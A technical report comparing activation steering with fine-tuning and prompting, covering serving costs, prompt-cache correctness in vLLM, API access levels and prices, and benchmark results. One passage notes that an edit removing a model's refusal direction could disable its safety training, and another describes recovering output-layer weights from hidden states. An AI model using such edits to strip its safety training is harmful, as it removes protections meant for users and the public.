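The standard version of vLLM does not support activation edits. Ko and colleagues write that they developed their plugin because vLLM lacks support for accessing or modifying important internal states. In Ko and Chen's comparison, vLLM can apply LoRA adapters and can extract hidden states through a feature designed for another purpose, but it cannot steer. An operator who wants activation edits has to install a plugin such as vLLM Hook or vLLM-Lens, or use a modified engine such as EasySteer or OrigaMI.

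Support for per-request steering is less clear in SGLang, another widely used engine. Yu and colleagues say that both vLLM and SGLang offer limited ways to extract internal values or attach plugins, which falls short of supporting such steering. Blum and colleagues have built OrigaMI only for vLLM, but they expect no fundamental difficulties in moving it to SGLang.

A plugin takes work to maintain because it depends on parts of the engine that change. Version 0 of vLLM Hook replaced one of vLLM's internal classes, while version 1 attaches through a different mechanism and requires a newer component of the engine. OrigaMI's developers have to choose the hook positions by hand for each new model design. Their prototype also doesn't isolate the memory of different edits, so it isn't ready for customers who want to upload their own code. It can't yet apply different edits to requests that share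 a cached prompt.

Retraining and redeploying a model disrupts its users less than Ko and colleagues claim when they argue that plugins are worth this trouble. An operator can start the new version on other machines and move traffic across before shutting down the old one. Restarting is also fairly quick if the weights are already on the machine. Blum and colleagues measured 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B. OrigaMI can switch an edit on or off in microseconds, which is useful for responding to an incident, but changes of tone rarely need that speed.

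### Serving many fine-tuned variants

A merged fine-tuned model needs none of this bookkeeping because the engine runs it as an ordinary model. CUDA graphs, compilers and continuous batching work without changes. If every customer should get the same behaviour, a merged model adds no serving overhead, which an activation edit can at best match.

Merging is less efficient when customers want different behaviours, because each merged variant needs its own copy of the weights and requests for different variants cannot share a forward pass. In the earlier calculation for LLaMA 2-13B, eight TPU chips generate at most 201 tokens per second for one request and 659 for a batch of eight. Eight variants with one request each, running on separate sets of chips, would use eight times the hardware to generate 2.4 times as many tokens as a single batch of eight. The loss of throughput per chip disappears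 if every variant has enough traffic to fill its own batches.

Unmerged LoRA adapters solve this problem in nearly the same way as a table of steering vectors. For a token i whose request uses adapter a, the server computes:

y_i = W x_i + B_a A_a x_i

The first term uses the same weights for every request, so the server computes it for the whole batch together. For the second term, it must select the right pair of small matrices for each token. Punica and S-LoRA introduced GPU operations that do this for many adapters at once. S-LoRA also keeps its adapters in the computer's main memory and loads into GPU memory only those that current requests use, so one server can offer thousands of them.

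Blum and colleagues explain why batched serving was easier to standardise for adapters than for steering. Adapters all make the same kind of change at known places in the model and differ only in their weights, so one well-optimised operation can serve them all. Steering edits can differ in where they act, what triggers them and what they compute.

An adapter moves much more data than a steering vector, however. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter of rank 16 for all the matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks has 42 million numbers and takes up 84 MB. A steering vector for each of the 32 layers takes up 0.26 MB in total. The difference grows with the number of variants in a batch:

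| Variants in one batch | Steering vectors, all layers | Rank-16 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 MB | 84 MB |
| 8 | 2.1 MB | 0.7 GB |
| 32 | 8.4 MB | 2.7 GB |

The server also has to read the model's 16 GB of weights at every step. A single adapter adds about 0.5% to that traffic, and 32 different adapters add 17%. If each request also has a cache of 2,000 tokens, the 32 adapters account for about 10% of all traffic. The server can read an adapter once for all the requests that use it, so a popular adapter adds less traffic per request. Using lower ranks or adapting only some of the matrices would reduce adapter traffic proportionally.

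Steering with a vector also takes fewer operations than using an adapter. An adapter adds two small matrix products to each of seven matrices per layer, or 448 across 32 layers, although an engine can merge some of them. Steering all 32 layers takes 32 additions. Each operation adds only a little time inside a CUDA graph, but the adapter needs fourteen times as many before merging.

If both ran in equally good software, a steering vector should slow a mixed batch less than an adapter would. This is an estimate, because Blum and colleagues did not include adapters in their benchmark, and measuring both on the same server would give better evidence. In practice, adapters have better software support. They work in standard vLLM, whereas a steering vector needs a plugin, and the wrong plugin mode can slow serving far more than an adapter's extra traffic does.

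vLLM-Lens accepts an adapter and a steering vector in the same request, so an operator doesn't always have to choose between them. An edit that removes a direction at every layer may not need a plugin, because it can be written as a rank-1 adapter, which the server can batch with other customers' adapters.

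## Edits and reused prompt caches

Prefix caching works because an unedited model always computes the same keys and values from the same text. An activation edit can change those keys and values, so a shared prompt may have to be processed again, which can take far more time than the edit itself.

### What an edit changes in the cache

Suppose a server adds a steering vector to the output of layer l. The next layer computes its keys from the edited hidden state. Leaving out the rotation that encodes a token's position, the key changes from k to k′:

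k = W_K norm(h)

k′ = W_K norm(h + αv)

An edit to the hidden states after layer l changes the keys and values that layer l + 1 computes. Attention then mixes the changed values into the hidden states, so every later layer also computes different keys and values. Layers 1 to l run before the edit, so their part of the cache stays the same.

To update an old cache, the server has to run the prompt through the layers above the edit again. It can't add a constant to the cache instead, because the change differs from token to token. Normalisation rescales each hidden state by a different factor, and the layers above the edit are nonlinear.

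A server that reuses the wrong cache raises no error. When an edited request reuses the cache of an unedited prompt, the edit acts only on tokens that weren't in the cache, which may weaken it. In the honesty test on Llama-3.3-70B, steering only the answer gave about half the score of steering all tokens, so reusing an unedited cache could lose much of the benefit. It is worse when an unedited request reuses the cache of an edited prompt, because one customer's edit then affects another customer's answers.

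Such errors can also spoil the search for a good strength. An operator who tests ten strengths on the same 500 prompts could fill the cache at the first strength and then reuse those keys and values for the other nine.

### Edits that leave the prompt's cache valid

In Kong and colleagues' experiments, RE-Control avoids this problem because it edits only the final layer's output, after the model has computed the token's keys and values. The sampled token becomes part of the text, so the same text still gives the same cache, for both the prompt and the answer. AISP also edits only the final hidden states, so a server could use one cached prompt for all 1,024 answers the method generates.

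Other methods edit earlier layers but only for generated tokens. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: contrastive activation addition, which adds a vector at every position after the prompt, and Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts selected attention heads throughout the answer. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so these edits can't change the prompt's keys and values. Customers with different vectors can therefore share one cached prompt.

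In the next turn of a conversation, the first answer becomes part of the prompt. vLLM caches generated tokens as well as prompts, so the model attends to the first answer's edited keys and values if they are still in the cache. If the server has deleted them to make room, it processes the answer again as prompt text, without the edit. The second answer could therefore depend on how busy the server was.

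An operator can prevent this by keeping edited answers out of the shared cache and always reprocessing them without the edit. For a 200-token answer on an 8-billion-weight model, reprocessing takes about 8 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations per second. To keep the edit instead, the server has to record which tokens it edited and how.

That record is more complicated for Cheng and colleagues' method, which starts each answer without an edit and uses a classifier to detect unwanted behaviour. When the classifier detects a problem, the method discards the last ten tokens and regenerates them with an edit whose strength depends on the classifier's output. One answer can therefore contain tokens generated with and without an edit.

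The server also has to discard the keys and values of the ten rejected tokens. vLLM stores the cache in blocks and can only append to a running request's list of blocks, so going back past the start of a block would probably require changes to the engine. But the method needed backtracking to beat the unedited model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Its combined score for truthful and informative answers was 80.6% with backtracking and 62.1% without it, compared with 66.5% for the unedited model.

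A cached prompt stays valid up to the first token whose activations are edited, so an operator can edit the question and answer and still reuse the cache for a shared system prompt. This may not work as well as editing every token. In the honesty test, the harmful instructions were in the system prompt, so leaving it unedited would probably have reduced the benefit.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes editing the cache itself after the model has processed the prompt, with no further edits during generation. A server could start from the ordinary shared cache, copy the blocks it needs to change and edit the copies.

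### The cost of editing every position

If an edit covers the whole prompt, the server needs a separate cache for each version of the edit. The cache key, which the server uses to look up stored blocks, must identify the vector, layer and strength as well as the text.

Consider a 4,000-token system prompt followed by a 200-token question on Llama-3-8B. In each of its 32 layers, the model stores keys and values for eight heads of 128 numbers. In 16-bit format, each token takes up:

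2 × 8 × 128 × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

The cached system prompt takes up 0.52 GB, 64,000 times as much as a steering vector for one layer. Twenty vectors need a separate cached copy each, 10.5 GB in total, which leaves less memory for active requests.

With a valid cache, the server only has to prefill the 200-token question instead of all 4,200 tokens. At 400 trillion operations per second, this takes 8 milliseconds instead of 168, not counting the work of attending to earlier tokens.

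This delay slows a busy server more than a single user might expect. Suppose the server generates 128-token answers in batches of 64, and each decode step takes 16 milliseconds, about the time an H100 needs to read the weights and 64 caches of this length. Each answer's share of the decode time is 128 × 16 / 64 = 32 milliseconds. Prefilling the system prompt again takes five times as long as that share.

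The loss shrinks when many requests use the same vector, because only the first has to process the system prompt:

| Requests per vector while its cache lasts | Average tokens to prefill | Average GPU time per request | Compared with a valid cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 200 ms | 5.0× |
| 10 | 600 | 56 ms | 1.4× |
| 100 | 240 | 42 ms | 1.04× |
| 1,000 | 204 | 40 ms | 1.00× |

Which row applies depends on how traffic is spread across customers as well as on the total. vLLM deletes the least recently used cache blocks first, so a customer who sends one request an hour may lose their cache between requests. A thousand such customers could cost far more to serve than one customer with the same total traffic.

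An engine could save part of this work by reusing the results computed by the layers below the edit. For an edit after layer 16, it would keep the keys and values of the first 16 layers and the hidden states that enter layer 17. Those hidden states take only 33 MB for the whole system prompt. Each new vector would then need half the prefill computation and half the additional cache. vLLM's cache keys identify blocks of tokens rather than layers, so an engineer would have to add this feature.

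### How vLLM builds its cache keys

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design document, explains how the engine recognises text it has already processed. vLLM divides the text into blocks and computes a hash for each full block, which is a short code that serves as its cache key. The hash depends on the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and any extra information that the block needs. Because each hash includes the one before it, a change at the start of a prompt changes the hashes of all later blocks.

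The document lists adapter IDs, image hashes and cache salts as examples of extra information. It doesn't list steering vectors, though they pose much the same problem as images. vLLM represents every image with the same placeholder tokens, so it needs the image hash to distinguish prompts whose tokens are identical but whose hidden states differ.

*RFC: Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O*, a February 2026 proposal to vLLM's developers, points to the same limitation. Prefix caching uses tokens to determine what it can reuse and doesn't account for workflows that pass hidden states in or out.

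A plugin that sends a vector with each request therefore has to handle the cache itself. Neither the *vLLM-lens* documentation nor Ko and Chen's README for vLLM Hook mentions prefix caching. The code may handle it anyway, but operators can't assume that it does. EasySteer, by Xu and colleagues, lets operators limit an edit to decode, which protects the prompt's cache but doesn't solve the problem for later turns.

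An operator could work around this with the cache salt, a piece of text that the sender adds to a request and vLLM includes in the first block's hash. vLLM provides the salt for privacy, so that customers can't use response times to find out what others have sent, but an operator could derive it from the vector, layer, strength and edited positions. Only requests with the same edit would then share a cache. The server should add the salt automatically, since a customer who forgot it could receive the wrong cache.

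When an edit begins at the question, the salt also changes the hashes of the unedited system prompt, so edited and unedited requests can't share cache entries for it even though they safely could. A better implementation would add the edit's identifier to the hashes only from the first edited block onwards.

Operators can also turn prefix caching off. According to *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, the engine then uses each KV cache only for the request that created it. This is safe, but every request must then process its whole prompt, even if it has no edit. In the example above, each request would take five times as much GPU time.

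An operator can easily check whether a plugin handles the cache correctly. With decoding set to always pick the most likely next token, the operator sends a long prompt without an edit, sends it again with a strong edit, then repeats the edited request on a server with prefix caching turned off. If the two edited answers differ by more than rounding can explain, the first edited request probably reused the cache from the unedited prompt.

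### Adapters and merged models

Like steering vectors, unmerged LoRA adapters need separate caches, because an adapter changes the matrices that produce keys and values, or the hidden states those matrices take as input. Each adapter in the example therefore needs its own 0.52 GB cache of the system prompt, and the table of GPU times applies to adapters as well. Adapters are easier to manage than steering vectors because vLLM already includes the adapter ID in the cache key. If an operator updates an adapter without giving it a new ID, the server could reuse caches from the old version.

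A merged model runs as a separate model with its own cache. Its server can identify a cached prompt by the text alone, because every request uses the same weights. Ten merged models need ten cached copies of the system prompt, as ten adapters do, in addition to ten sets of weights.

If a steering vector applies to every request at every position, the operator also needs no extra cache key while the vector stays the same, but has to clear the cache whenever it changes. Clearing the cache matters when an operator switches off a faulty edit in an emergency, because an old cached prompt would still carry the effects of the edit into new answers.

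DroidSpeak, a Microsoft Research system listed on the online reference page *KV cache*, reuses caches across fine-tuned variants of the same model. A similar method might work for steering vectors, but an operator would have to test how much reusing caches weakens the edit.

### Compared with a steering prompt

An operator can also ask for the behaviour in the prompt. Wu (2025) compares the memory and computation needed for a steering prompt and a steering vector in the Stanford blog post *On representation steering*, and concludes that the extra memory and computation for the prompt are negligible in long contexts. A 100-token instruction takes up about 2.5% of the cache in a 4,096-token context, while a vector takes up almost none.

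Wu's absolute cache sizes are 16 times too small for Llama-3-8B, because the calculation assumes that a layer stores 64 numbers for each key and each value, whereas this model stores 1,024. A 400-token prompt also takes up nearly 10% of a 4,096-token cache, whereas Wu concludes that a prompt of 50–400 tokens adds less than 0.06% to computation or cache size once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens.

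The cached keys and values for a 100-token instruction take up 13 MB on Llama-3-8B. The server has to read them for each request at every decode step. For a batch of 64, this adds 0.84 GB of memory traffic per step, which takes about 0.25 milliseconds on an H100. That is 1.6% of a 16-millisecond step, close to OrigaMI's average overhead of 1.84%.

Wu's comparison leaves out prefix sharing, which can make the prompt much cheaper than the vector. If the operator puts each customer's instruction after the common system prompt, all customers can share the first 4,000 tokens. If the instruction comes first, the blocks differ from the start and customers can't share anything. For 100 customers who each want a different behaviour:

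| Method | Total cache for system prompts and instructions | Tokens to prefill on a customer's first request |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction after the system prompt | 1.8 GB | 300 |
| Instruction before the system prompt | 53.7 GB | 4,300 |
| Vector or adapter at every position | 52.4 GB | 4,200 |
| Vector from the question onwards | 0.5 GB | 200 |

The last column assumes that the server has already cached the shared text. An operator who wants many behaviours should therefore try an instruction after the system prompt, or a vector that leaves the system prompt unedited, before resorting to editing every token. Either option would still need testing to see whether it produces the wanted behaviour.

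### Speculative decoding

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. If the large model accepts enough of them, the server produces more than one token each time it reads the large model's weights.

Suppose the draft model gives token x a probability p(x) and the large model gives it q(x). The standard method accepts a proposed token with this average probability:

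a = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

In speculative decoding, when the large model rejects a token proposed by the draft model, the method samples a replacement so that the final text follows the large model's distribution exactly. If the operator edits only the large model, the text follows the edited distribution. The draft model can't weaken the edit, but the large model may reject more of its tokens.

The loss depends on how much the edit changes the token probabilities. If it moves 5% of the probability from some tokens to others, a can fall by at most five percentage points. A strong change of style could move much more. With k proposed tokens and the same chance of acceptance for each, one pass produces on average:

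(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) tokens

With four proposals, this is 3.4 tokens when a is 80% and 2.3 when a is 60%, a drop of 31%. *Learning Harmonized Representations for Speculative Sampling* cites earlier work showing that the speed-up is proportional to the number of accepted tokens, so the lost speed could be many times the overhead of adding the vector.

These acceptance rates are only illustrations. No one seems to have published measurements of an edited model paired with an unedited draft model. A merged fine-tuned model can have the same problem if its operator keeps the original draft model.

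*Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding* (Berdoz, Rheinboldt and Wattenhofer, 2025) identifies mismatch between the draft model and the large model as the main limitation of speculative decoding. Its method computes a steering vector from the large model's hidden states and adds it inside the draft model. According to the paper's project page, this doubled the number of accepted tokens for Vicuna-7B with a 160-million-weight draft model, even without retraining the draft model's weights. The same method might help with an edited model, since its hidden states would carry information about the edit to the draft model. The operator could also fine-tune the draft model on the edited model's answers.

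Speculative decoding could also make RE-Control faster. Checking four proposed tokens gives the server five final hidden states at once. RE-Control edits each state independently, so it could optimise all five in parallel. Launching GPU operations accounts for most of the 25 milliseconds that 30 updates take, so updating five states would probably take little longer than updating one. If a pass produced 3.4 tokens, the delay would fall to about 7 milliseconds per token. Kong and colleagues did not test this combination, and stronger edits could reduce the gain by causing more proposed tokens to be rejected.

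## Access to hidden states on closed and open models

An operator who has a model's weights can use any of the methods described so far. Many organisations instead use a model through its developer's API, so they can change only what the API allows. Most can still fine-tune some model this way, but few can edit activations without switching to an open model and running it themselves.

### Levels of access

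| Access | What the customer can do | Methods this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | send prompts and read answers | instructions in the prompt, generating several answers and keeping the best |
| Token probabilities | also see how likely the model found certain next tokens | scoring answers, training another model on the probabilities |
| Fine-tuning service | upload examples and use the tuned model | supervised fine-tuning, sometimes preference tuning or reinforcement learning |
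| Hidden states | read and change them during generation | steering vectors, RE-Control, AISP |
| Full weights | run and change any part of the model | all of the above, merged adapters, edits stored in the weights |

A provider can offer one kind of access without the ones above it in the table. For example, a closed model may come with a fine-tuning service but no token probabilities. Some edits need more than access to hidden states. Training BiPO's vector or FLAS's block also requires an interface that can run a backward pass through the language model, but RE-Control doesn't need that backward pass.

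A customer with text-only access and a reward model can still generate many answers and keep the one it scores highest. GPT-4 rated answers chosen this way about as highly as those from AISP's search, but paying for 1,024 answers per question is rarely sensible.

Some text interfaces also let customers add a fixed number to the score of chosen tokens, which is equivalent to one very limited activation edit. If W is the matrix that turns the final hidden state o into token scores, adding a steering vector to o gives:

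W(o + αv) = Wo + αWv

The last term is the same at every step, so a fixed edit to the final hidden state only makes certain tokens more likely, whatever the context. Steering vectors are usually added to a middle layer, and the later layers can process them differently in each sentence. A customer can't reproduce this context-dependent effect by adjusting token scores.

### Why fine-tuning doesn't reveal the weights

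A fine-tuning service takes in text and gives back access to a model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer uploads a file of examples, ideally at least 100 to 500, and chooses a base model. The customer can also set the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the adapter size. Google trains the adapter on its own machines and returns the address of an endpoint, where the customer sends prompts. The customer never sees the original weights or the adapter.

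An activation edit needs access to the forward pass twice, first to record the hidden states used to compute the vector and then to apply the vector.

The provider of a closed model could accept 500 contrast pairs from a customer, compute and store the steering vector, and let the customer choose its strength with each request. This would reveal no more about the weights than a fine-tuning service does. The provider could therefore sell fixed activation edits while keeping its weights secret, though it would need a serving engine that supports them.

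RE-Control would be harder to sell. If the customer ran the value function on their own computer, the provider would have to send out a hidden state for every token and wait for the edited version. With a network round trip of 30 milliseconds, this would add 3.8 seconds to a 128-token answer, plus the time for the 30 or more updates per token. To avoid the network delay, the value function would have to run on the provider's GPUs, where the updates would still delay every other request in the batch.

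### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On 2 July it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027.

In November 2026, the fine-tuning price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models* covered only two models. The base prices below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini*, the reference pages for those models. All prices are per million tokens:

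| Model | Training | Base model, input / output | Tuned model, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $25 | $2.00 / $8.00 | $3.00 / $12.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $5 | $0.40 / $1.60 | $0.80 / $3.20 |

One pass over 5 million training tokens would cost $125 on GPT-4.1 and $25 on GPT-4.1 mini. The surcharge for using the tuned GPT-4.1 reaches $125 after 125 million input tokens or 31 million output tokens. A model with the fine-tuning merged into its weights takes no more computation per token than the original, so the surcharge comes from how OpenAI prices and hosts these models, not from fine-tuning itself.

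OpenAI also offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model. According to its *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API*, OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, plus the usual token prices if an OpenAI model graded the answers. The November price list no longer includes o4-mini.

A fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI plans to shut down both GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes one on 5 January will be able to use it for nine days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity for longer. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown, on 14 October 2026, although under its own policy the minimum for generally available models is six months.

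The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Tuned GPT-4.1 costs 30 times as much for input and 24 times as much for output. For the same input price, a customer could give Luna a prompt 30 times as long, with instructions and examples. To change a model's tone, a longer prompt is probably worth trying before paying to train a model that will be available for only weeks more.

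Google is expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI closes its own. In October 2026, Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November. These are Google's faster, cheaper models. Tuning for the larger Gemini 4 models doesn't appear in the October or November notes.

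Google also offers preference tuning, which Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes as training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the same kind of data that DPO uses. Google offers reinforcement learning as a preview, in which customers can write the reward function in Python or use a model to score answers. Someone with a reward model for RE-Control might therefore be able to train Gemini with a similar reward.

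Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the same price for serving tuned and base Gemini models on the global endpoint, but charges 1.5 times the base price for tuned models on other endpoints. Base prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash are 10% higher on those endpoints than on the global one. If the 1.5 multiplier applies to those higher prices, a customer who must keep data in the EU pays 65% more for a tuned model than a customer on the global endpoint.

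The surcharge was hard to avoid until 2 November 2026, when Google began serving tuned Gemini 3 models on the global endpoint. Training prices vary widely between models. For the old Gemini 1.5 generation, Google lists $8 per million training tokens for Flash and $80 for Pro.

Customers can also fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to the software company Tessl. This report is second-hand, so a customer would need to check with Amazon which Claude models can be fine-tuned and at what price.

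### Hosted services for activation edits

OpenAI's price list doesn't include activation edits, and Google's tuning services for Gemini train the model instead of steering it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, made the best-known commercial attempt to sell edits. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, its service, Ember, let customers search for features found by a sparse autoencoder, change their values and save the result as a variant of the model. API Evangelist, a directory of software interfaces, calls Ember the first hosted service of its kind and lists Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B among its models.

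Ember showed that a provider can sell edits to a model's hidden states without giving customers the raw states, though it did this only for open models. In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, its article promoting the method to engineers, saying that it had deprecated the Ember API. API Evangelist reports that the company is moving its work to a broader platform called Silico.

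The remaining hosted options are mostly for research. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features inside language models, offers steering on Llama 3.3 70B. According to its *Fall Update*, a batch request can contain up to four prompts of up to 256 tokens each, far too few tokens for a product with a 4,000-token system prompt.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research project, lets researchers edit the hidden states of large open models. They write an edit with nnsight, a Python library, and NDIF runs it on its own GPUs. An operator could use such a service to test whether a vector works before renting hardware. Building a product on it would be risky, because a shared research service has no obligation to keep a company's chatbot online.

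Training services for open models are easier to find. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker lets customers write their own training loop, then download the resulting LoRA adapter and serve it elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a more automatic service that offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Both services let customers fine-tune an open model without managing training hardware, but editing hidden states during generation still requires a server that supports it.

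### Why providers withhold hidden states

One reason is that hidden states reveal information about the weights. The token scores are z = Wo, where o is the final hidden state. Suppose a customer can see both o and the full list of scores. If each hidden state has D numbers, the customer can collect D independent examples, put the hidden states into the columns of a matrix H and the scores into the columns of Z, and calculate:

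W = ZH⁻¹

In a model with 8,192 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the output layer that a customer could recover from hidden states has about a billion weights. Earlier layers are harder to recover because they aren't linear, but their hidden states would still help a competitor train an imitation, since each one contains thousands of numbers and the text shows only the chosen token.

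Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this risk in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they recovered the output matrices of two small OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear transformation, using only information about token scores and no hidden states. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. A provider that restricts token scores for this reason is unlikely to sell hidden states.

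Safety is another reason to limit access, because an edit that removes the direction a model uses to refuse requests could disable much of its safety training. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered inputs and outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features.

Steering and fine-tuning can both weaken refusals, so safety doesn't fully explain why providers sell only fine-tuning. Another reason may be that providers can read training examples and reject harmful ones, whereas a customer's steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Providers could mostly avoid this problem by accepting contrast pairs and computing the vectors themselves.

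Fixed edits need not slow a server much, but the provider would have to maintain a modified engine, separate the prompt caches and test each new model with edits switched on. Fine-tuning also takes work, but standard engines already support adapters, which have an established market.

### What it costs to leave a closed API

A customer who needs activation edits will usually have to rent GPUs and run an open model. The easiest way to isolate this expense is to compare it with an open model's price on an ordinary API. For example, Google charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for Gemma 4 26B. The model's weights take up about 52 GB in 16-bit format, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU.

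Suppose renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, or $2,190 a month, and each request has a 200-token prompt and a 128-token answer:

| Requests per day | Google's API, per month | One GPU, per month | GPU compared with API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $32 | $2,190 | 67× |
| 100,000 | $325 | $2,190 | 6.7× |
| 1,000,000 | $3,249 | $2,190 | 0.67× |

An API customer pays only for the tokens used, while a rented GPU costs the same even when it is idle. The last row assumes that one GPU can handle all the traffic, which averages 12 requests per second. Real traffic has peaks, so the operator would probably need a second GPU, which would also keep the service running if the first one failed. Paying for two GPUs would remove the cost advantage of renting, even at a million requests per day.

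Operators with little traffic could save money by switching the server off at night, since restarting it is fairly quick. Running it for eight hours a day would cut the first row's bill to $730, still more than 20 times the price of the API.

Staff can cost more than the hardware. Someone has to update the engine, maintain the steering plugin and respond when the server fails. If this takes half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it adds about $8,300 a month. At 10,000 requests a day, the total is more than 300 times the API bill. An organisation that runs its own models already has most of these expenses, so its extra cost of access is close to zero.

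For a customer leaving an expensive closed model, running Gemma 4 26B on one GPU would be cheaper, at least before staff costs. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so 100,000 of these requests a day would cost about $5,100 a month. However, Gemma 4 26B is much smaller and may not do the same work well enough.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That gap may not matter for a product that only needs a capable chatbot with a particular tone. It matters more for difficult programming or research tasks, because a steering vector can't supply abilities that the open model lacks. The estimate is for the strongest open models, which may need several GPUs, and models that fit on one GPU are likely to be further behind.

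Fine-tuning a closed model can mean starting from an older one. The GPT-4.1 version that OpenAI still lets some customers tune dates from April 2025, 19 months before the November price list. Age is only a rough measure of ability, but OpenAI customers who want a modified model might get a better one by switching to an open model than by tuning what OpenAI offers.

An operator who moves to an open model can fine-tune it too, so the move doesn't automatically favour activation edits. A customer who is satisfied with a tunable Gemini model doesn't need to move. For them, choosing an activation edit over fine-tuning means paying for GPUs and staff, and accepting any loss of ability, just to get access to hidden states.

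A customer could also avoid hosting an edited model permanently by distilling its behavior into a closed model. They could rent a GPU for a few hours, generate answers with the edited open model and upload the good ones to a fine-tuning service. For 10,000 examples of 328 tokens each, one training pass would cost about $82 at GPT-4.1's fine-tuning price. This requires no access to the closed model's hidden states because the model would learn only from text, but it might also learn the open model's mistakes.

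### Editing by the model's own developer

The developer of a closed model already has the weights, the GPUs and the engineers, so it can edit activations without any of these access costs. Anthropic did this in May 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, after its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic strongly amplified this feature in a version of the model that the public could use for 24 hours, and the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. The demonstration showed that a developer can run an activation edit on a public service, but a single day gives little indication of what it would cost to keep one running for years.

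## How reliably each method changes behaviour

The Golden Gate demonstration showed that editing activations can change what a model writes, but few customers would accept a chatbot that keeps returning to one subject. An operator needs the new behaviour to appear reliably without making the rest of the answer worse. A method that often fails at this can cost more per usable answer than a slower method that works.

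### RE-Control compared with PPO and DPO

Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with PPO and DPO, both using LoRA adapters, on Vicuna-7B with the HH-RLHF dataset. They plotted the results and called RE-Control "a competitive alternative" to LoRA fine-tuning, but did not state a margin or test whether chance could explain the differences.

Their other results for the same model and dataset help to interpret the word "competitive". GPT-4 compared each method's answers to 300 prompts with the answers that people had preferred in the dataset:

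| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Vicuna-7B | 57.6% |
| Fixed steering vector | 64.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 66.0% |
| RE-Control | 75.6% |
| RE-Control with the instruction | 80.3% |

RE-Control was tested on only 300 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its result runs from about 71% to 80%. If the comparison with fine-tuning used the same test, PPO or DPO could be several points better or worse than RE-Control without the test showing a clear difference.

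The test may also favour longer answers. Kong and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the level of detail, and in one of their examples the unmodified model's answer stops after three words, while RE-Control's fills a paragraph. The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. On Falcon-7B, controlled decoding with a prefix scorer raised the average reward by 0.96 and RE-Control by only 0.07, yet RE-Control won 58.0% of GPT-4's comparisons and controlled decoding won 49.6%.

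The fine-tuned baselines may have been weak. Kong and colleagues tuned RE-Control's settings on held-out prompts, but they list only one configuration each for PPO and DPO. The DPO run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is low for LoRA, so a higher rate might have improved its results.

Even a perfect comparison on one model from 2023 would be weak evidence about current models, which have usually had much more preference training and may gain less from either method. Ashrafi and colleagues later tested more models with more judges, and their results mostly favour DPO.

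### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models. Prompting did best, and fine-tuning came second.

The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of three grades, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Any other answer scores between 1 and 2, so a method's average score limits how many of its answers can have avoided a zero. For Gemma-2-2B-IT, the scores that Jin and colleagues collected give these ranges:

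| Method | Average score | Answers without a zero grade |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 9–18% |
| LoRA adapter | 0.641 | 32–64% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 37–73% |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 37–74% |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 51–100% |

At least 82% of DiffMean's answers failed completely in some respect, but so did at least 27% of the prompted ones. The concepts tested may have caused some of these failures. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that many are very specific, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", so they suit only some prompts. A warmer tone suits almost any answer, so an operator who wants one might see fewer failures.

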